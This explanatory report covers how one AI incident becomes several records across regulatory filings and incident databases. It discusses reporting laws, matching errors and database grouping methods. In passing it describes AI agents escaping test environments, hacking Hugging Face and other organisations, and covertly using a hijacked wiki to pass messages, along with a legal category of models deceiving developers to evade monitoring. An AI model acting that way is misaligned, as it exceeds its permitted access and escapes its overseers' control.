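# Duplicate reports of the same AI incident in merged incident databases

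## How one AI incident becomes several records

AI incident databases collect accounts of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) notes that both rely largely on news coverage. Reports required by law are becoming another source. European law requires developers of frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

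There is good reason to merge these sources when estimating how often frontier models cause serious trouble and whether the rate is rising. But the merged data may include the same event several times, so a plain count of entries would overstate the number of incidents.

### One incident, five reports

In an invented example, a developer is testing a new model as an autonomous agent on 2 March. The agent gets out of the test network, reaches the control system of a water-treatment plant and switches off a pump, and a worker is injured. The developer discovers this on 5 March. In this example, the event is serious enough to fall under both European and Californian law. California's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, allows 15 days from discovery for reporting. Five accounts of the event follow.

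| Date | Account | Details given |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Developer's filing to the EU AI Office | Event on 2 March, one person hurt, plant not named |
| 18 March | Developer's filing to California's Office of Emergency Services | Event on 5 March (the day of discovery), one person hurt |
| 24 March | First news story | "Early March", plant named, model not named |
| 14 April | Developer's follow-up to the AI Office | Start moved back to 28 February, two people hurt |
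| 16 April | Second news story | Model and plant named, two people hurt |

The *incident* is the event at the plant, which is what one wants to count. Each of the five accounts of it is a *report*. A *record* is one database entry, based on one or more reports. The number of records depends on how the people who run each database file the reports. If the AI Office attaches the April follow-up to the March filing, and a news-based database lists both news stories under one entry, a merged pool holds three records. If every report gets its own entry, the pool holds five.

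Reports can far outnumber incidents. In 2022, the AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports covering more than 300 incidents, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posted conversations in which AI systems appeared to scheme against their users. They reduced 895 incident reports to 698 unique incidents, so their total would have been 28% higher if they had counted reports.

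Deciding where one event stops and the next begins also takes some judgment. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database opened *Incident 1604* for OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It had 12 reports when a separate entry, for an Anthropic research model that had compromised another company's application, had 16. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) puts events at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into a single record, which overlaps with both of the other entries but matches neither. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns people who count incidents that the two databases define "incident" slightly differently, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found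 no consensus definition. Anyone checking whether two records match therefore has to decide first how much to count as one incident.

### Replication is normal, duplication is the problem

Much of the evidence on duplicates comes from medicine. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harms after they go on the market, relies mostly on reports of single cases from patients, doctors and manufacturers. It has the longest experience with duplicates because drug companies must send the same case to authorities in many countries, and those authorities have pooled their cases for decades, especially in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of more than 30 million reports.

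The review *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) defines duplication as "multiple, unconnected records" of the same potential adverse event. From here on, a *duplicate* is one of two or more unlinked records of the same incident in the same database or pool. Records that have been linked are no longer duplicates, because they can all stay on file without anyone having to count the incident twice.

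*Replication* means sending the same case to several recipients. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (van Stekelenborg, Kara and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven drug companies made 7.6 million submissions of 2.5 million case versions over three years, or 3.0 submissions per version. The companies were mostly following the rules, which differ between regulators. The developer in the invented case does the same by filing in Europe and in California. Each office then holds one record of the plant incident and correctly counts it once. When the two databases are merged, the incident can be counted twice.

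There are good reasons to allow duplicate reports, since authorities have different jobs and territories. Illinois requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An emergency planner and a prosecutor will presumably use the same filing differently. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

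Extra reporting channels also add facts. Wei and Heim give the example of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife in the United States. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that others had already submitted. A rule against repeat reporting would have lost that added information. This is a reason to keep repeated reports and link them, and it should apply at least as strongly to AI, since a developer, a customer and a victim may each see a different part of an incident.

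However, one incident does not always produce several records. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August 2026 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law. Some incidents will reach one regulator, some three, and some none, so dividing a merged total by the number of regulators will not correct it for duplicates.

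### The routes to a duplicate

Filing with several authorities is the route most specific to the new AI laws, and it creates duplicates even when developers follow the rules. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) acknowledges that the EU's reporting rules for medicines "cannot avoid duplicate reporting". When a developer reports an AI incident to two authorities, both filings come from the same company, and probably the same team, so they should resemble each other. They may still differ where the forms require different information, as with the date of the event and the date of discovery in the table above.

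Duplicates also arise when several people independently report the same event. The European Medicines Agency gives the examples of a patient and a doctor who both report one drug reaction, and of several doctors who treat the same patient. Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in could come from a developer, a victim, an outside investigator (the research nonprofit METR) and many journalists. Such accounts share fewer details than two copies of one filing, so they are harder to match.

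A *follow-up report* corrects or extends an earlier report about the same incident. It doesn't inflate the count as long as it stays linked to the original. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, a study by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describe how a duplicate arises when someone codes a follow-up as a new report, which gives it a new case number and leaves the database with two cases.

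Replication also multiplies follow-ups, because each version of a report may go to several recipients. Van Stekelenborg and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug case with one initial report and three follow-ups, for four versions in total. Authorities want different updates, so the company sends the first version to two of them, the second to three, the third to two and the last to one. The authorities receive eight submissions about one patient and end up with different versions of the facts. In the real data, by the time a case reached its sixth version, about 30% of the median company's recipients had not received every version.

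For AI, this is likely to matter most in the worst incidents. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for high-severity events, with a quick first notice and later amendments, because investigating a complex model takes time. Phased reporting is sensible for emergency response, but it makes matching records harder. In the invented case, the AI Office learns in April that the event began on 28 February and hurt two people, while California's record still lists 5 March and one person. Someone comparing the two records in May will find that they disagree on both points only because California's record is missing an update.

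The last route is copying from one database to another. Kiguba and colleagues list merging databases as one cause of duplication, and Janiczak and colleagues found that 42% of the duplicates in their FDA sample mentioned another regulator's database, compared with 11% of the other reports. National authorities send drug cases to companies, which send them on to other authorities.

Regulators do not yet exchange AI incident filings in a comparable way, but press coverage can have a similar effect. In September 2026 The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relayed a Reuters report that the European Commission had confirmed the filing. The incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki and used it to pass messages, had happened in the spring. A news-based database that added the September story could therefore contain a record that derives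 from the regulator's file but is dated months after the event. An analyst might then count the incident twice, or mistake the news record for independent confirmation of the filing.

### Missed links and false merges

Whoever cleans up a merged pool has to decide whether two records describe the same incident, and can make two kinds of error. A *missed link* leaves two records of one incident separate, so the count is too high. A *false merge* treats records of different incidents as one, so the count is too low and an incident is lost. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say both errors are possible in their own work, so their count of 698 could be too high or too low.

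The two July 2026 entries in the AI Incident Database show why it is hard to avoid both errors at once. In each, a frontier developer's model broke into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the entries are dated 19 days apart. A loose matching rule (same month, same kind of event) would wrongly merge them. A strict rule requiring the same developer, victim and date would keep them apart, but it would also split the two filings about the water plant, which give different dates (2 March and 5 March).

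Janiczak and colleagues measured this trade-off in drug reports, using a language model to score how similar the written narratives of two reports were. Among reports from a single safety review, which all concern the same drug or drug class and the same kind of harm, a cut-off that caught 92% of the duplicate pairs also flagged 30% of the pairs that were not duplicates. A higher cut-off would flag fewer non-duplicates but miss more duplicates. Reports of frontier AI incidents are probably also hard to tell apart, because they involve a handful of developers and, so far, a few recurring kinds of event. With the same information, lowering one error usually raises the other. Better information, such as a case number that every recipient records, can reduce both.

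The European Medicines Agency tells reviewers to treat two cases as separate unless they are certain the cases are duplicates. Its example is a newborn with a reaction at a vaccine injection site. Another report may match on date, reporter and medical history and still concern a different baby from the same clinic. For a regulator looking for harm, this preference seems right, because a false merge can hide a victim, while a missed duplicate mostly wastes time. Someone who wants an accurate total has less reason to prefer one error over the other.

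### Why a small pool is more sensitive

A pool of serious frontier AI incidents might hold a few dozen events. If 3% of records were surplus copies, the total would be about 3% too high in a pool of any size. But the error varies more in a small pool, because one much-repeated incident can change the counts substantially. Suppose the water plant incident produces five records and 29 other incidents produce one each. The pool then has 34 records for 30 incidents, and all four extra records come from one event. If the water plant incident and two others injured people, the pool has seven injury records for three injury incidents. In a database of millions, four extra records would barely change the total.

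Duplicates are also unlikely to be spread evenly across incidents. Van Stekelenborg and colleagues found that serious drug cases, which most authorities want to see quickly, were duplicated more than average. Serious AI incidents will probably also attract more filings, follow-ups and press coverage, so the incidents that matter most to readers of the statistics may be the most overcounted in the merged data.

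Duplicates are a problem even in large drug databases, because analysts seldom use all the data at once. They look for one drug paired with one reaction, and common methods can flag such a pair on as few as three reports. The European Medicines Agency cites a warning from researchers that one or two duplicates may then severely distort the analysis. A pool of frontier AI incidents is about that small even before anyone divides it by developer or type of harm.

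A patient person could compare all 780 possible pairs in a set of forty records by hand, which would be impossible with 30 million records. This only helps, however, if the records contain enough detail to tell one incident from another.

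## What the reporting laws require, and what they leave out for matching

An analyst can match two filings only on facts that both contain. Developers have little reason to volunteer details about their own accidents, so their filings will probably contain little beyond what the law requires. Neither the European nor the Californian list of required details includes a number that would link one filing to another, and California's list also omits the name of the model.

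### The duties

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Such models are roughly what American laws call frontier models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

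According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that the European Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance with the Act, which sets no number of days itself. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The days run from when the developer learns that its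 model was involved. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

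- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

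The governor of New York signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendments brought the act's key definitions closer to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

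| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must file | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | One of four serious outcomes | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
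| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Later information | Updates every four weeks, then a final report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report |
| Public output | None under Article 55 | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |

Illinois has a fourth regime, under a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its 72-hour deadline is the same as New York's.

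In the invented water-plant example, the developer discovers the incident on 5 March. New York's filing would be due on 8 March if its law applied, the EU's on 10 March if the developer treats the incident as a cybersecurity breach, and California's on 20 March. Each filing would describe the same incident at a different stage of the investigation. After that, only the EU requires the developer to keep its regulator up to date. California and New York allow amended reports but don't require them, so an early mistake about the date or the number of injured can stay in a state's file for good.

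Under New York's "reasonable belief" test, some developers will file within 72 hours and later find that there was no critical safety incident. A New York record with no counterpart in California could therefore be a real incident that California's office missed, or a false alarm that the developer never corrected.

### High-risk systems in Europe

Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that employers use in hiring. According to the European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025), providers of these systems will report serious incidents to national authorities.

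It is unclear whether Article 73 applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), partly because technical standards and national arrangements were running late. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the obligations on high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

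However, the amended timetable postpones only certain sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The rule that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so the most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but binds almost nobody until December 2027. This is an inference from the timetable, and the Commission or a court could read it differently.

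Once Article 73 has practical effect, Europe will have another source of duplicates. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on another company's frontier model, and the tool illegally rejects thousands of applicants. The toolmaker would report to a national authority. The model's developer would report to the AI Office and perhaps to the same national authority. The two companies would use different templates, and the toolmaker might know who the applicants were while the developer knew only the model's outputs.

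The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover incident reports about general-purpose models, but it does address overlap with some older laws. Financial firms already report major computing incidents under other EU rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft would require these firms to file an additional AI Act report only when fundamental rights are involved, which should keep many bank incidents out of the Article 73 files.

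### Duplicates within one regime

Duplicates can arise within European data alone. The most likely source is the phrase "as appropriate" in Article 55 of the Act. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, omits the phrase and says that developers should report to the Commission "and national competent authorities". A cautious developer might well send its report to authorities in every country where people were harmed. If EU officials later combine the AI Office's records with national ones, a single incident could appear several times.

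Scheduled updates mean that one incident can produce many documents. A developer that takes 18 weeks to resolve an incident files six: a first report, updates in weeks 4, 8, 12 and 16, and a final report. If it sends all of them to both the AI Office and one national authority, the total is twelve. The staff who receive them have to attach each one to the right case. The template may not help them much, since act legal remarks that "one would expect" it to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that it doesn't.

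Commitment 9 also lets a developer group several similar incidents in one report, provided that it meets the deadline for the earliest. The AI Office might then hold one record for five break-ins while another regulator holds five. A program that pairs each European record with at most one American record would miss at least four of the matches, however good its information was.

In California, members of the public may also report critical safety incidents. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, uses its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to direct both developers and the public to the same confidential portal. If the developer and ten people at the water plant each submitted a report, the portal would receive eleven reports of the same incident. The witnesses might not know which company made the model, and the developer might not name the plant, so either side's reports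 could lack the facts most useful for telling incidents apart.

Large developers also use the portal to submit regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company could mention an incident in a summary after reporting it separately. The law also allows, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents with less powerful models. If an incident involves models from two companies, each company must report it.

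When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has a similar rule, and Wiley notes that the warning does not replace the 72-hour filing. The police are unlikely to keep a database of AI incidents, so this second report could create a duplicate only if someone adds emergency records to the merged database. Illinois is a more direct source of duplicates because every report there goes to two recipients.

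European developers have a duty that could reduce duplicates. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, summarises Commitment 9 as requiring developers to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. The developer receives these reports and can combine them before filing its own. But developers must also monitor media reports and incident databases, so a filing with the AI Office may begin with a news story. Information can therefore be copied from the press to the regulator as well as from the regulator to the press.

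### What the forms include

The Commission published its reporting template on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template's fields as in line with the information that Commitment 9 requires. Commitment 9 requires nine items, seven of which belong in the first report. California's statute lists only four items for reports to its emergency office, and Illinois uses the same four, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* shows.

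| Useful for matching | EU, under Commitment 9 | California and Illinois, by statute |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Not listed | Not listed |
| Filings made elsewhere | Not listed | Not listed |
| Date | Start and end, or best approximations | One date |
| Model | Listed | Not listed |
| Victim or affected group | Listed | Not listed |
| Type of event | Resulting harm | Reasons the incident qualifies |
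| Account of the event | Chain of events, evidence, root cause | "Short and plain statement" |
| Internal use of the model | Not listed | Listed |

These lists are minimums. The AI Office may well give each case a number, and California's portal may have more questions than the statute requires, though the state's public page doesn't list the portal's questions. But an AI Office number would help match reports only if the developer also included it in the California report, and nothing in California's statutory list would prompt the developer to do so. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission issued its template as PDF and Word files. Officials would need another step to turn a completed document into a numbered database entry.

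New York has the most freedom to improve its reporting requirements. The law allows the office that will receive reports, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as "as-yet-unnamed", to issue regulations, including on what developers must report after a critical safety incident. The office could require the name of the model and a list of other regulators that have received a report. California also has unsettled questions, including how to triage incident information, which Singer and colleagues list among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation.

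The laws differ on which dates a developer reports. The European developer gives the incident's start and end dates, or its best estimate of each. California's statute requires "the date of the critical safety incident". If an agent broke into a system in February and caused an injury in March, that date could fall in either month. A hurried employee may also enter the day of discovery, as in the water-plant example. An analyst can allow for this by accepting a Californian date anywhere within the European interval or a little after it, but this also matches more unrelated incidents.

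A rough calculation shows how well the Californian fields can distinguish duplicates from unrelated records. Suppose the forty records all describe different incidents, spread evenly over a year, over the four legal types, and between internal and external use. Two records then have a one in eight chance of agreeing on type and internal use, and a one in 365 chance of falling on the same day. Among the 780 possible pairs, about 0.3 would be expected to match on all three, so an exact match would seldom be a coincidence. About two unrelated pairs would match if the analyst accepted dates up to three days apart, and about eight if only the month had to agree.

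Real incidents cluster, since a developer may run the same risky test for weeks, so the true numbers would be higher. The comparison between Europe and California is weaker still, because the European harm categories don't correspond to the four Californian types and internal use isn't on the European list. Matching then depends heavily on the short statement. If a developer writes only that "a model gained unauthorised access to a third-party system", the description could fit many incidents. Naming the model, the victim and the day would make reports easy to match, but of these details the statute clearly requires only a date.

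### What outsiders will see

Good fields help with matching only if the people doing it can read the reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same, and the EU's AI Act has its own confidentiality rules. As a result, academics and journalists can't compare the filings. There are sensible reasons for this secrecy, since a report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet, and developers might write much vaguer reports if competitors could read them.

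In California, the public gets only an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information", due from 1 January 2027. New York's begins a year later. Incidents can't be matched from totals like these. If California announced seven incidents and the AI Office nine for the same period, the combined number of distinct incidents could be anything from nine, if all of California's were also in Europe's, to sixteen, if none were. Adding a New York total of five would raise the upper limit to twenty-one and leave the lower one at nine. Only someone with access to the files could narrow the range, by saying how many incidents the offices have in common.

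The periods may not match either. California's report covers incidents that the emergency office has reviewed since its previous report, so an incident that a developer reports in December and the office reviews in January belongs in the following year's total. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so an incident that only a member of the public reported may never enter the total. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In a year with only a few incidents, it may be able to publish little more than a number.

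Officials have more scope to compare reports than outsiders do. Under SB 53, California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The statute doesn't mention other states' regulators or the EU, so it is unclear on what basis Californian officials could compare cases with the EU's AI Office. Passing a report to the federal government also creates another copy. SB 53 does allow the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, which could prevent some of this duplication.

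### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

The definitions in the reporting laws make it doubtful that every regime has a record of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, even though it was one of the most prominent AI incidents of the year.

There is a good case for a report under the European rules. Commitment 9 sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Testing is probably no excuse, since Recital 115 covers incidents that arise from the "development or use" of a model. But a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four outcomes in the Act itself. A developer could argue that a break-in with no serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights is not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline doesn't apply. The argument for reporting would be stronger if the agents reached personal data, because data protection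 is a fundamental right in the EU. The filing that the Commission confirmed in September concerned a different event, the takeover of the German wiki.

The break-in fits California's description of dangerous conduct quite well. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control. But no deaths or injuries were reported, which rules out two of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The reported harm was also nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, which seems to rule out a third.

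The event could still qualify under the remaining category, deception, if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company is the first to judge whether both conditions were met. The exclusion for tests doesn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking ability. Mission Local reported that the state considered the event below the threshold.

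The break-in happened in July, but the European and Californian deadlines would run from OpenAI's own discovery. If OpenAI learned on day 0 that its agents were responsible, a European report would have been due by day 5 if the event counted as a cybersecurity breach, or by day 15 if it counted as serious harm to property or fundamental rights. California's deadline would also have been day 15, had the event qualified. New York's law was not yet in force, so it set no deadline. If the same event happened in 2027, New York's law would apply a definition much like California's, although New York's officials could interpret it differently.

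So one regulator could correctly have a record of an event while the other, given the same facts, has none. An analyst who finds the event in the AI Office's files but not in California's can't conclude that California's record is missing or badly described. After the event, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If California lowers its reporting threshold, its incident count will rise even if the models behave no worse, and more of its incidents will also be in the AI Office's files.

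The number of incidents is also debatable. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said on 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations of "misaligned activity" by its models. The models had bypassed these organisations' security controls or harmed their websites and services. Under Commitment 9, a developer might group many such events in one report. In California, each of the 100 organisations could describe its own event through the public portal. Even without a clerical error, one office might then count one incident and the other 100.

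California's attorney general opened an investigation, served a subpoena and, on 16 November, sued OpenAI. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". California may have a detailed legal case about an event that is absent from its own incident statistics. The court papers may be the better source for matching, because they identify the developer and the victim and are mostly public.

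## How existing AI incident databases group reports

Because the regulators' files are confidential, outsiders who want to compare records of AI incidents have to rely mostly on databases built from news coverage. The people who run these databases have decided thousands of times whether a new article describes a new event, and their methods can lead to very different results. For example, the AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face break-in, while the OECD's monitor has at least eleven records that include it.

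### Editors and numbered incidents

Human editors at the AI Incident Database save each article, court filing or company statement as a report, then attach it to an existing numbered incident or create a new one. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to search first under likely names, places and alternate spellings, and to ask for a review if they are unsure. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes software, available to editors since 2022, that suggests similar incidents.

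Editors file further articles about an event under its existing incident number, along with any later lawsuit or investigation. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, the regulator's notice goes under the original incident. Editors date an incident by when the harm happened and use an article's publication date only as a last resort. If two numbers turn out to cover the same event, editors can retire one and redirect it to the other.

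The AI Incident Database dates its entry for the Hugging Face break-in 11 July 2026, which the editors inferred from Hugging Face's account. The entry has grown through dated notes, which record Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its models were responsible, and a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published on 25 September.

In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database home page was number 1828. The database may hold slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire some numbers. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, about four reports per incident.

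The current guide dates from October 2026 and its rules are defaults that editors may depart from, so older entries won't all follow them.

### Automatic grouping at the OECD

The OECD's monitor groups reports with software. It starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models discard clusters that don't concern AI incidents or hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and write a summary of each remaining cluster from its top three articles. The software then finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries and uses a language model to check whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the cluster becomes a new record.

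OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the software collects articles about an event for four days. Later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The software writes the summary when it creates the record, so it omits anything that emerges afterwards. This approach should work well enough for a story that is over within a week, but it is poorly suited to frontier AI incidents, where the developer, the victims and the cause may become public weeks apart.

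The eleven records that include the Hugging Face break-in are dated from 21 July to 6 September 2026, and seven of them are almost entirely about it. The first was the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* followed four days later and dates the attack to 11–13 July. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* followed a day after that and dates it to 22 July. On 27 August, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* covered the attack again as part of a story about a new feature of OpenAI's coding agent.

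The four-day limit can't explain all of this, because two of the records have the same date, 28 July. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds four other platforms as victims, while *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* adds a customer of a cloud company. The language model probably classified them as separate events because the victims differed.

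The monitor also makes the opposite mistake with the same events. On 10 August *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* put incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot into one record. Such records are hard to clean up later. If an analyst merged any two records that share an incident, this one would link the Hugging Face records to the records about Anthropic, and all of them would be counted as one incident. The analyst has to split the combined record first or leave it out of the count.

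Spelling differences can also complicate grouping. Two records dated 19 April 2026 describe unauthorised access to an Anthropic model and look like duplicates. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) spells the model's name "Mythos", while *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* spells it "Mitos", perhaps from a translated article.

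At the end of September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards, nearly ten times the AI Incident Database's highest incident number. Much of that gap must come from automatic collection and the inclusion of hazards. Some of it is duplication, but the Hugging Face case is a poor guide to how much, because few AI incidents stay in the news for two months. The software has far fewer chances to create a second record of an incident that is covered for only one day.

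### AIAAIC and databases that copy others

A third database is AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC). People compile it by hand and number the entries using their own system. It had roughly 900 incidents in 2024. Paeth and colleagues describe it as covering similar public reports by a different method.

AIAAIC also covers controversies, such as possible copyright infringement, that may not meet another database's definition of an incident. An AIAAIC entry may therefore have no counterpart in the AI Incident Database because the two differ in scope, rather than because a link was missed. When both databases cover an event, their entries should be fairly easy to compare, because both have a description and fields for the date, developer and deployer.

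However, the two databases are not independent. By 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 incidents to the AI Incident Database, so an incident that appears in both may be based on one person's research.

Some databases take all their incidents from another database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. Anyone who merged the tracker with the AI Incident Database would count those incidents twice.

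### What counts as one incident

Even when articles are grouped correctly, it can be unclear how much a single incident should cover. The AI Incident Database distinguishes incidents from *issues* and *variants*. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A variant is a separate incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms.

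In the water-plant example, a demonstration that an agent could reach the plant's pumps would be an issue. If the agent switched a pump off, that would be an incident. If the same agent later switched off a pump at another plant for much the same reason, that would be a variant.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced variants in 2022, partly because its authors expected generative models to produce far more incidents than editors could index one by one. Editors may still give a repeated event its own incident number if grouping it would hide who was involved or where it happened. The count of incident numbers is therefore only an approximate count of events, as some recent entries show. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the others from the database's home page.

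| What happened | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Scammers used AI images of missing dogs to trick two Florida households, three months apart | 2 |
| Delivery robots from two companies hit bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart | 2 |
| A romance scam in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people | 1 |
| Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users | 1 |
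| AI agents from a testing firm caused three events involving the research group Epoch AI | 1 |

Most of these choices are reasonable. Taiwanese prosecutors treated the romance scam as one operation, and one entry for it is more useful than 20,000. The robots belonged to different companies, so a program that matched on city, type of accident and approximate date would wrongly merge their incidents. But the table lists more incidents for two dog owners than for 20,000 romance-scam victims, which is a problem for anyone who uses the number of incidents to measure harm.

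The guide lets editors give one number to a campaign and another to an event within it, if the event has its own date, victim or consequences. Paeth and colleagues mention separate entries for Russian disinformation campaigns and for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. If a campaign entry includes an event that also has its own number, a simple total counts the event twice, even though both entries follow the editors' rules. Anyone who pools the data has to count either campaigns or single events, not both.

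Some incidents have no clear boundaries. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some families lost their children to foster care. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as thousands, one for each wronged family. Two databases could easily choose different start dates, and a program that matches reports by date would then fail to identify them as duplicates.

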